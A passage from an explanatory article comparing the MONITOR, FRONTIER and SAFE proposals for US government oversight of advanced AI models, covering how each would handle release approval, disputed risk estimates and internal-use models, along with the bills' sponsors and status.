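| Who would check models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government could stop a release | The Commerce Secretary could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Developers would need approval before releasing advanced models | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
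| Status | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on December 3 | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

The proposals would probably treat an unresolved conflict differently. Under MONITOR, a developer couldn't release an advanced model without approval, so the developer would have to wait. Under FRONTIER, officials would apparently have to step in to stop a release, so the developer could go ahead if they did nothing. Under SAFE, the government would have its own test results and wouldn't have to choose between two outsiders' accounts. Under all three, officials would still need a rule for deciding whether to use 0.001 or 0.02.

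SAFE also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of their work. Hashim argues that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. If a developer and a reviewer disagreed about the speed of that research, the government could use these limits to slow it down while they investigated.

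Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, but it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on matters such as auditing. Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor, has not formally backed the revision.

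Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the leaked text as much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said these powers are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A risk of 1 in 50 a year is four times the tolerance in the worked example, but officials might struggle to call it immediate, especially if the developer still maintained that the risk was 1 in 1,000.
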